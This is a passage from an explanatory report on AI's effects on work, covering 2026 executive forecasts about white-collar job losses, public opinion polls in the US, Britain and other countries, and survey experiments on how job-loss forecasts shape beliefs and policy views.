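Some of the other tasks were new ones that AI had created. At workplaces with no policy to promote chatbots, about 8 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers promoted them. Marketing staff wrote and revised prompts, and lawyers drafted rules for using AI. Over a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10 percent reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

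These new tasks are examples of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect. They are good news for anyone worried about losing a job, but they also take up time that AI was supposed to free. Checking homework for signs of AI may not make the teacher or the student better off.

Both sets of figures are open to doubt. People may overestimate how much time a tool saves them, since they have to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Official records of hours can understate the savings, because a salaried employee who finishes early and spends the afternoon reading the news still has the same recorded hours. But few of the Danish workers said they used the time this way, even though the survey gave them the chance to say so.

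Most employees are paid for a fixed number of hours, so saving time does not by itself shorten their workday. Someone who finishes a report by noon usually gets another to write. A freelancer who charges by the project can stop at noon, but only until competitors with the same software lower their prices.

AI can even make work more demanding. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described this in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), a field study of an American technology company. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to other people, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. They also started more tasks because AI made starting easy. The study covers a single company and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how common this is. Payroll records would miss this kind of extra work, since salaried employees don't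 earn more for working through breaks or in the evening.

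## 2026: executives revise the claim while the public stays pessimistic

In 2026, three prominent AI executives restated their predictions about AI's effect on jobs, mostly in milder terms. Polls from that year found no similar change in public opinion.

### What the executives said

Amodei made his strongest statement in January, in a 38-page essay he wrote to "jolt people awake", according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world*. He called AI "a general labor substitute for humans" and expected it to "disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years". He thought AI more capable than everyone might exist in one to two years. Lichtenberg adds that Amodei warned of a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

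In May 2025 Amodei had told Axios that AI could eliminate half of these jobs in one to five years. "Disrupt" is weaker than "eliminate", because a job can change completely without disappearing. The period was still one to five years, so if he was counting from the new essay, the end of it had moved from May 2030 to January 2031.

In February Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, predicted a much shorter timeline. He told the Financial Times that the tasks of white-collar workers, including lawyers and accountants, "will be fully automated by AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*).

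Amodei sounded more hopeful on May 5, when he appeared with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he said, people do the other 10 percent, and that 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei credited the argument to the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok.

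Amodei also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine-tenths of an accountant's work instantly, the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the accountant could finish at most ten times as many accounts.

The argument describes what people with jobs will do, and it would hold even if few people had jobs. If each accountant could do ten times as much work, an industry with 100 accountants would still need them all only if customers bought ten times as much accounting. By Bessen's formula, that would require an elasticity of demand of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, the industry would need only 32 accountants.

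Amodei did not promise that demand would grow that much. He said companies could either do the same with less or do more with the same, and that the second option "requires creativity". He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

Three weeks later Altman spoke by video to a conference in Sydney held by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had reversed its own AI job cuts the year before. Claims Journal reports that he said OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said "my intuitions were just off". He no longer expected a "jobs apocalypse", but he defended his earlier warnings and said the danger "still may" prove real.

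Altman based part of his reasoning on his own experience. He had let an AI system answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI", which convinced him that people care about dealing with other people, and he went back to answering some of the messages himself. This is weak evidence about employment, because people who write to the head of OpenAI usually want his attention in particular, while a customer who asks a bank about a missing payment may not care whether a person answers.

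Suleyman clarified his forecast on a podcast released on June 8. According to Mousicos, Suleyman said he expected AI to help office workers complete their tasks, not to replace their roles altogether. His February remark had also been about tasks, but a Fortune headline in May described his forecast as 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI". Mousicos similarly misreported Amodei's forecast, which covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs, as covering all white-collar jobs. This made Amodei's change of tone look larger than it was.

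Later coverage described Amodei as having become more optimistic, but he repeated his warning in June, the same month as the podcast. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone did to prevent it, and that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He denied trying to be a "prophet of doom". He called lasting job loss undesirable and dangerous, and wrote that Anthropic encouraged its customers to find new sources of revenue instead of only cutting costs.

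### Changed forecasts and changed emphasis

Someone changes a forecast when they give the same event a different probability, size or date. If they only talk more about one part of the same view, they have changed their emphasis.

Altman said that a specific development he had expected had not happened, and concluded that the future of jobs would be different from what he had thought. He gave no numbers, so nobody can tell how much his forecast changed.

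Amodei mostly changed emphasis. In January he had already argued that people would not keep the last tenth of a job indefinitely, and in May he described the period when they still have it. Someone can consistently believe that AI will first make accountants ten times as productive and later replace them.

His June essay is worded more cautiously than January's. In January he called AI "a general labor substitute for humans", but in June he wrote that it might be "a more general economic substitute for human cognitive abilities" than earlier technologies. He no longer mentions physical work, and he says only that AI might be a more general substitute than those technologies were. But the two essays also describe different events. In January he gave a share of entry-level jobs that AI would disrupt within five years, and in June he wrote about lasting job loss. He could see a "decent possibility"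 of lasting job loss and still be nearly certain of the disruption.

Suleyman's clarification is harder to classify. Someone still has to do a task that AI only helps with, but not one that it fully automates. Either he meant help all along and worded his February forecast badly, or he lowered the forecast in June.

The executives' statements from early in the year are easier to check than the later ones, because they came with dates.

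| Forecast | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2026 | May 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI will disrupt half of them | January 2027 | January 2031 |
| Amodei, January 2026: AI may be more capable than everyone | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Suleyman, February 2026: AI will fully automate white-collar tasks | February 2027 | August 2027 |

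In May and June neither Altman nor Amodei gave a date for job losses. Amodei still gave one for the technology, writing in June that if progress continued for another year or two, it would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His statements about jobs had become vaguer even though his confidence in the technology had barely changed.

In July McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a finding that AI had not raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg notes that McCrory did not rule out his employer's more pessimistic view, since standard economic models allow for a far more drastic outcome if AI begins to automate innovation. By December, the later deadline in Suleyman's original forecast was about eight months away, and lawyers and accountants were still doing many of their tasks themselves.

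### Explanations for the change of tone

Altman, Amodei and Suleyman work for competing companies, and all three used milder language between May 5 and June 8. Commentators have offered several explanations.

The most flattering explanation is that they looked at the employment data. This fits Altman well, since he said he had expected a larger effect by now, but it fits Amodei less well. US unemployment was 4.2 percent both when he made his forecast in May 2025 and in June 2026, so he had little reason, based on the rate, to be more hopeful in May 2026 than in January, and even less reason to sound alarmed again a month later.

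One year without mass unemployment is also weak evidence against a five-year forecast of it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that AI will cause mass unemployment within five years, and that it is equally likely to start in any of them. They are then putting 12 percent on each year and 40 percent on it not happening in the period. If the first year passes without it, 48 percent is left on the other four years, so the chance is now 48/(48 + 40), or about 55 percent. They would have slightly less to worry about, but no grounds for dropping the warning.

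A second explanation is money. In the week before Altman's speech, Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for a public share sale. Reuters had earlier reported that the company might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. A company about to sell shares has reasons to avoid frightening regulators and the public, but it also has reasons to tell investors that its product can do the work of millions of people, which is how Mechanize arrived at a market of $60 trillion. A share sale could therefore explain either a milder or a more extreme forecast, so the timing of Altman's speech is poor evidence of his motive.

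Public hostility is the third explanation. Lichtenberg suggested in May that either Amodei had learned something new or talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging for a company that was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation. Altman mentioned people who accused him of "fear mongering". Amodei wrote in June that he saw opposition to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI.

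Public hostility to AI was not new in May 2026, however. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. Public concern that had been steady for three years does not explain why three executives responded to it within five weeks, unless something else had made it matter more. Amodei also would not have written a month later that lasting job loss might be unavoidable if his main aim had been to calm people.

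Differences in audience explain Amodei's changes at least as well. He spoke about job growth to banks, which buy Anthropic's products and employ people whose work AI might do. He wrote about lasting job loss in an essay on what governments should do. Each time, he emphasized the part of his view that was most relevant to the audience and most useful to Anthropic. He also warned the bankers about disruption and told legislators that AI would create new opportunities, but newspapers reported each occasion as a change of direction.

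The data, OpenAI's plans and the hostility were all present at once, so the order of events cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the executives reached similar conclusions separately or copied one another. The explanations do predict different behaviour if unemployment among office workers rises. An executive who follows the data should then become more alarmed, even if alarm is unpopular, while one who is managing public opinion should sound calmest.

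### What Americans expect

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, after all three executives had softened their language. It asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, or would not make much difference. People could also answer "not sure". The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

| Answer | August 2024 | June 2026 |
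|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% |
| Not much difference | 14% | 10% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% |

The increase in pessimism came from people who had been neutral or undecided. Only 5 percent were optimists in 2024, and the share was the same two years later.

These Americans and the executives disagree less than it seems. Altman said that AI had not yet eliminated many jobs, and Pew asked about the next 20 years, so someone could accept everything Altman said and still choose "fewer jobs". The question also doesn't measure how large a change people expect. A person who expects 1 percent fewer jobs in 2046 gives the same answer as one who expects half of them to disappear, so the 71 percent are not all predicting mass unemployment.

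Opinion changed most among adults under 30, of whom 61 percent expected fewer jobs in 2024 and 73 percent in 2026. The share rose 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 3 points among those aged 50 to 64, and 5 points among those over 65. Researchers have also found the clearest decline in hiring among young adults, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Many young adults have applied for those jobs or know someone who has, so they may be responding to experience as much as to forecasts, but two surveys 22 months apart cannot separate these influences.

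General unease about AI has followed a different course, with most of the increase among Americans over 30 coming before the end of 2023. Among those under 30, it has continued to rise, with the share more concerned than excited going from 31 percent in 2021 to 55 percent in 2026. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, describing AI as programs that learn tasks people typically do, so the comparison with that year is approximate. Neither Amodei's warning in 2025 nor the milder statements of May 2026 visibly affected the figures for the whole population.

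For a newer poll, the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience questioned more than 7,300 American adults online from October 1 to 26. They combined six measures into an index that runs from 0 (entirely negative about AI) to 100 (entirely positive). Berkowitz (2026) reports a first score of 41.8 in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*. Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points on whether AI would lead to faster economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs.

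Berkowitz reads this as a gap between what people expect AI to do collectively and what they expect it to do to them individually. But the number of jobs in the country is also a collective matter, and people who doubted that it would rise were not predicting the loss of their own jobs. The scores also do not establish that the same people expect both growth and job losses. Suppose 45 percent expect faster growth and 35 percent do not, while 20 percent expect more jobs and 50 percent do not. These numbers give roughly the published scores, yet the 45 percent who expect faster growth and the 50 percent who do not expect more jobs could be entirely different people.

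Expecting a jobless boom makes economic sense, because output can grow while employers need fewer people. In June, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a similar future with "hypergrowth" and "hyper-inequality". Many Americans seem to agree with his more pessimistic statements on this point.

The CivicScience poll also shows less extreme pessimism than Pew's survey, where "fewer jobs" led "more jobs" by 66 points, more than twice the CivicScience margin. People may have changed their minds between June and October, but the difference in questions is a more likely cause. Someone who thinks AI will make no difference to employment has an obvious answer in Pew's survey, but a less obvious one when asked whether AI will create more jobs.

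### Rich and middle-income countries

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 37 high- and middle-income countries. In 34 of them, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026). South Korea and Australia were the most pessimistic, with 76 percent expecting fewer jobs, followed by the United States with 71 percent.

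A median of 46 percent expected fewer jobs, 9 percent more jobs and 13 percent not much difference, while 25 percent were unsure. Pew calculated each median separately, so the numbers do not add up to 100. Nigeria was the only country where optimists outnumbered pessimists, 27 percent to 26, effectively a tie. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common response was "not sure".

Part of the difference between rich and poorer countries comes from how many people were unsure. Excluding those people, 83 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with roughly 68 percent in the median country, which narrows the gap from 25 points to about 15. Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are also more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with less money and education are more often unsure.

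The kind of work people do probably matters as well. Language models mainly affect office work, which is more common in rich countries. The International Monetary Fund estimates that 70 percent of British workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, a high share even for a rich country because so many Britons work in services. A farmer or a market trader has less reason to see a chatbot as a competitor. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes another international poll from 2026, by the research company Public First, in which concern about office and entry-level jobs was also especially strong in advanced economies.

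TechSpot reports that people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be more worried about its effect on jobs. But much of what people hear about AI and jobs consists of forecasts and layoff announcements, so those who have heard more don't necessarily know more about what has happened to employment.

An older Pew survey suggests that rich countries have not always been the gloomiest. In 2018 Pew asked people in ten countries whether automation would lead to significant job losses. People in Greece, South Africa and Argentina, two of which were middle-income countries, were the most certain that it would, while Americans were the least pessimistic, at 65 percent (Taipei Times, 2018). Americans have since ranked among the most pessimistic in another survey.

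The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the change in ranking is only suggestive, but it fits how the technology changed. In 2018 "automation" brought to mind robots and factories, and Frey and Osborne had told the public that low-paid manual workers were most at risk. By 2026 the best-known machines wrote reports and computer programs. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, most people in all ten countries surveyed already expected machines to cause serious job losses, so the AI companies did not create this belief.

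### Other people's jobs

King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 69 percent of British workers were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. Only 38 percent were worried that AI would replace them in their own job, including 16 percent who were very worried, and 55 percent were not worried. From April 16 to 29, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 employers.

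These answers can all be reasonable because the two questions are about different things. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine in ten workers would be right to think their jobs were safe, but they would still have good reason to worry about a recession, their children's prospects or the tax needed to support the unemployed. The gap between 69 and 38 percent therefore does not prove that anyone is deceiving themselves.

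To find a real inconsistency, researchers would have to ask workers how likely AI is to take their own job within five years, and what share of all workers will lose their jobs to AI in that time. If the average answers were 10 percent and 30 percent, the workers as a group would be wrong about at least one of them, because the average risk across all workers has to equal the share expected to lose their jobs.

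People seem to make an exception for themselves on other questions about AI too. In the same survey, 60 percent thought AI had harmed other people's ability to think, while 27 percent thought it had harmed their own. Optimism about one's own job may therefore be part of a wider habit. That habit has limits, though, since Americans expect more harm than good from AI for themselves as well as for society, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026).

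Workers also know their own jobs better than anyone else's. An accountant knows that one client sends receipts in a carrier bag and has to be phoned about each one. The same accountant may think a paralegal just reads documents, and assume AI can do that. AI researchers gave much later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task, perhaps because thinking about an occupation brings such details to mind.

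Hearing about other people's job losses widens the gap further. Axios reported that more than a quarter of young adults in an August 2026 poll had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. In the YouGov poll that Dixon commissioned, about 3 percent of employed Americans said they had lost a job to AI. Both polls can be accurate. If the true share is 3 percent and each person knows how ten others are getting on at work, the chance of knowing at least one person who has lost a job to AI is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 percent. Many people who haven't lost a job to AI themselves will therefore know someone who has, and will reasonably think such losses are common.

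Workers' confidence about their own jobs varies with the kind of work they do. Among British workers, 45 percent of graduates were worried about being replaced, compared with 34 percent of non-graduates. This fits estimates that office work is highly exposed to AI. In the United States, by contrast, Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* found that workers with low and middle incomes were more likely to expect AI to reduce their own opportunities. Their jobs may be less exposed, but they have smaller savings and less choice of employer, so any given risk is more frightening.

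### What employers and the public disagree about

The King's survey put many of the same questions to employers, meaning people who make decisions in businesses with more than ten staff.

| View | Public | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more | 17% | 48% |
| AI will create twice as many jobs as it displaces by 2030 | 25% | 47% |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years | 56% | 59% |
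| AI is now mainly replacing workers | 32% | 12% |
| AI is now mainly assisting workers | 24% | 56% |
| In five years AI will mainly be replacing workers | 47% | 23% |

Employers are far more optimistic than the public about the total number of jobs, but slightly more likely to accept Amodei's 2025 forecast about entry-level ones. These views are compatible if employers expect to hire fewer beginners and more workers of other kinds. People can also agree that something "could" happen without thinking it likely. About as many employers as workers worried about the economic effects of job losses (King's gives both 63 and 64 percent).

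The public was more cautious about the present than about the future. Almost half knew that employers were advertising fewer entry-level jobs than in 2022, but only 10 percent named AI as the main cause. The most common answer, from 31 percent, was a combination of causes, which is close to what economists have concluded. University students were more likely to blame AI, at 19 percent, and to believe, wrongly, that vacancies had increased.

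People also don't seem to base their pessimism on how many jobs they think AI could affect. The median guess was that 35 percent of British workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, half the International Monetary Fund's estimate. Yet 57 percent expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment. Telling people the IMF's figure might alarm them more.

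Employers have the advantage of seeing what AI is doing now inside a company, but they also have a reason to prefer the word "assisting". Twenty-two percent said they had already made people redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, but only 12 percent described its main effect as replacing workers. The share reporting redundancies or reduced hiring was 29 percent among large employers and 9 percent among small ones. An employer could honestly report both a cut in hiring and a main effect other than replacement if, for example, it cancelled one vacancy and gave 200 staff a chatbot.

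Employers and workers also disagreed about the benefits. Eighty-six percent of employers said AI had improved productivity, but 47 percent of the workers who use it said it had made no real difference to how well they did their jobs. Some of the improvement may be in speed, which workers would not necessarily count as doing their jobs better. When asked how they would like to receive the gains, more people chose higher pay than shorter hours, as people have generally done since Keynes's time.

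Respondents gave all of these answers before Amodei's appearance with Dimon on May 5, so the survey cannot show whether the executives' milder statements reassured anyone in Britain. Employers were already optimistic about total employment.

Other surveys of executives sound much more alarming. TechSpot cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99 percent expected AI to lead to job cuts within two years. But executives can expect some cuts and still expect to employ about as many people as before. Those surveyed by the Atlanta Fed expected only a very small reduction. Executives can also change their plans. Meta cut a tenth of its workforce in 2026, then abandoned a second round after AI produced disappointing results and employees resisted.

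## What experiments show about changing people's expectations

Opinion polls cannot show whether forecasts about AI make people pessimistic, because people who read a lot about AI also differ from others in age, occupation and politics. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly dividing people into groups, giving each group a different text and then asking everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their answers can be attributed to the texts.

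Short texts about AI and jobs have usually changed people's answers by a few percentage points. They affect general opinions more than support for particular policies, and have little effect on what people expect for their own jobs. The one very large effect was on trust in democracy, and it came from a comparison that makes a large difference likely.

### The beliefs people start with

Most people already have a view of AI before a researcher shows them anything. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. They asked respondents to think about a company that adopts generative AI and to predict eight effects, including those on its profits, prices, product quality, and workers' skills and wages. They sorted the 5,027 people with complete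 answers into four groups using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people who answer many questions in similar ways. Researchers using this method choose the number of groups themselves.

| Group | Share | What its members mostly expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Higher profits, but also higher prices, worse products, lower wages and less hiring, as AI replaces workers' skills |
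| Complementers | 33.5% | Better workers and better products, but also higher prices and less hiring |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little change of any kind |

The Complementers are optimistic about AI but not about the number of jobs. Together with the Substituters they make up 71 percent of the sample, and both groups tend to expect companies to hire fewer people. They differ mainly on whether AI makes the remaining workers more valuable, which a poll only about whether AI will reduce jobs would not show.

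When asked to choose up to three government policies from a list of ten, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to pick taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, while Complementers more often chose education and retraining. American Substituters were also more likely than American Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, but Canadian Substituters leaned towards the left-wing New Democratic Party. These are correlations, and the American pattern may have changed since the Trump administration allied itself with AI companies.

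People hold these views with little technical knowledge. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues asked 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose among three explanations of how language models work (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Only about 24 percent chose the correct one, that the models use prediction techniques, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Yet 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The experiments mostly suggest that people are not easy to persuade, despite knowing little about the subject.

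Borwein and colleagues ran a small experiment in which all participants watched a video of ChatGPT helping an employee write a press release and answer a customer. Some participants, chosen at random, also read about the benefits AI could bring to different types of workers. Reading this made no substantial difference to their predictions, perhaps because the video influenced them more than the extra text.

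### How far a published number changes a forecast

*Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how people respond to an estimate of job losses. It was published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that, according to "a well-known study on AI", generative AI could replace 14 percent of current jobs in the future. Another group read the same sentence with 47 percent. The text did not name the study or give a date.

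The 47 percent figure came from Frey and Osborne, and the 14 percent figure was the lowest of Goldman Sachs's exposure scenarios, not the OECD estimate of the same size. Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" instead of "exposed" because they thought people would find "exposed" ambiguous. Reporters had made the same change when they turned technical estimates into forecasts of job losses, so the experiment fairly tests the effect of what the public read.

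Before and after reading the number, participants estimated what share of jobs AI would replace within one, five and ten years. Their median answers beforehand were 10, 20 and 30 percent. The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese, after the researchers removed people who had answered 0 or 100 percent.

Many participants ignored the number. Forty-six percent of the Americans and 59 percent of the Japanese gave exactly the same ten-year forecast as before. On average, each additional point in the published number raised ten-year forecasts by about 0.07 points in the United States and 0.11 in Japan. The two published numbers are 33 points apart, so among Americans who started with the same forecast, those who read 47 percent ended up

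0.07 × 33 = 2.3 points

higher than those who read 14 percent. The difference was 3.6 points in Japan. For forecasts one year ahead it was only about 1 point in Japan and less in the United States.

An estimate more than three times as high therefore changed expectations very little. Even some of this change may not reflect a new belief, because people tend to give higher numbers after seeing a high one, which psychologists call anchoring. Americans who were sure of their ten-year forecast responded about a third as strongly as those who were not.

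An explanation may persuade people more than a number. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2023) tested this in *The End of Work Feels Near*, using an early 2019 survey of 5,147 people in the American and German labour forces. The economist Melanie Arntz had earlier helped to reduce the 47 percent estimate to 9 percent. One group read that digital technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. The text cited a published study of robots in rich countries, in which total hours worked had not fallen.

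On average, people who read this became less concerned about rising unemployment, by 0.15 standard deviations compared with people who read nothing. If answers follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile of concern to about the 44th. The effect is small, but about as large as the difference in concern between Americans who trust the government and those who don't.

A different group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people, and their views hardly changed. About 90 percent of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally, so little in the text was new to them. The reassuring text probably had more effect because it contradicted what most people believed.

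We can't conclude from these two studies that an explanation works better than a number, because the studies used different texts in different years and measured different outcomes. The evidence in the reassuring text was also about robots and earlier software, so a reader in 2026 could accept all of it and still expect AI to affect jobs differently.

### Worry and the date of the forecast

Executives who forecast job losses have often given dates only a few years away. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarises a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a near date causes more alarm than a distant one. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a certain year. The year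 was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the group that read the date 2060 was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

Which date people read may also have made no difference. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and the difference between two groups would need to be about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If reading 2060 raised worry by 0.12 and reading 2026 raised it by 0.10, only the first result would be significant, although they are almost the same. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found a modest increase in concern about unemployment, as one would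 expect if every date had a similar small effect.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't find a near date much more frightening than a distant one, but only weak evidence that they find a distant date more frightening. Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months may have worried the people who heard it roughly as much as a forecast of 30 years would have.

### Other people's jobs and one's own

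Most of these texts describe the whole economy, and people do not seem to apply them to themselves. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, reading a pessimistic or an optimistic speech about AI had no significant effect on how likely participants thought they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years. In the experiment by Arntz and colleagues, the reassuring text slightly reduced people's concern about their own prospects, but the change was small enough that it could be due to chance.

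American workers make the same distinction outside experiments. *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Boston Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that in 2025 only 10 percent were concerned about losing their own job to AI, while 60 percent expected it to lead to layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry.

The one partial exception comes from Aoki and colleagues, who found that Americans who raised their forecast of job replacement also expected weaker demand for the kind of work they do, especially if they were well educated. Someone can expect weaker demand and still feel secure in their own job, for example because they plan to retire soon or think their employer values them.

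Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of their 1,041 British participants use generative AI directly. These people did not rate the risk to themselves any higher either, and they viewed the technology more positively afterwards. The systems they tried could do much less than current ones, so the result may be out of date.

### Support for policies

Battiston and colleagues ran the largest experiment on policy views, between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Participants in three of their four groups read a short speech by an imaginary politician:

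- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons". The politician promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs. The politician promised to promote AI.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised to do both.

The fourth group read no speech. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave two reasons, and chose among petitions they could later sign on Change.org. The table shows, in percentage points, how each speech changed the answers compared with no speech.

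| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic speech raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene to about 71 percent, from 64 percent among those who read no speech. The effect was 10.8 percentage points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany it was 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

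The speech forecast job losses and promised to protect workers, so some readers may have agreed with the promise without changing their minds about jobs. People who mentioned job losses may also have been repeating what they had read a minute earlier. But the optimistic speech also promised government action, and it reduced demand for intervention, so the promise alone cannot explain the results.

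More people also dropped out of the groups that had a speech to read, because they had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. Those who left were more often young, less educated and on low incomes. Battiston and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to similar people who stayed, and the effects became slightly stronger.

The speeches had much less effect on support for particular policies. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, by similar amounts. This suggests that thinking about AI for a few minutes led people to select more policies. Support for taxing companies that use robots depended more on the speech's content, and was clearly higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Support for innovation tax credits rose 3.3 points after the optimistic speech and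 3.6 after the balanced one.

Similarly, the texts in Menon and Zhang's experiment raised concern about unemployment but not support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Both experiments suggest that a frightening forecast can persuade people that there is a problem without persuading them to support any solution.

This may be partly because people respond in opposite directions, and an average over everyone would hide most of these differences. Before showing participants their reassuring text, Arntz and colleagues asked them whether technology would make human work more or less valuable. After reading it, those who expected work to become more valuable wanted less government intervention, while those with neutral views wanted somewhat more. Pessimists did not change their policy views.

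The pessimists accounted for most of the fall in concern about unemployment but, oddly, wanted as much government help as before. Perhaps they favoured unemployment benefits and training for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a general distrust of markets.

Showing people what AI can do may affect their policy views differently from telling them about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The video changed their support for restricting the technology by taxing automation and regulating AI, but not their support for traditional redistribution. The British participants who tried generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left. They did not feel at greater risk themselves, so they were probably thinking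 of other people.

These findings on redistribution conflict, and the experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. A legislator could reasonably conclude that pessimistic forecasts make voters want the government to act on AI, but not that they make voters want a basic income.

### Trust in democracy

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, studied whether seeing AI as a replacement for human labour affects how people view their political system. They began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for their politics, background and attitudes to technology.

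Europeans' views of AI and jobs were milder than the publicity for the study suggests. The average answer was 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, which is 8 percent of the way from neutral to the most pessimistic answer. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* describes this average as "well above the neutral midpoint".

The average can be 3.16 without a majority believing that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. If 36 percent of people choose 4, 44 percent choose 3 and 20 percent choose 2, the average is 3.16, but only 36 percent have said that AI destroys more jobs. Yet LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) said that a majority believed AI was displacing more labour than it created opportunities. With 37,079 respondents, the researchers could be confident that the average was above 3, but it was only 0.16 above. The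 data are from 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

To test for cause and effect, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Each person read a scenario in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. People who read the job-loss scenario reported more erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog reports that the effect size counts as "very large". An earlier version of the paper describes the same pattern among 400 Americans.

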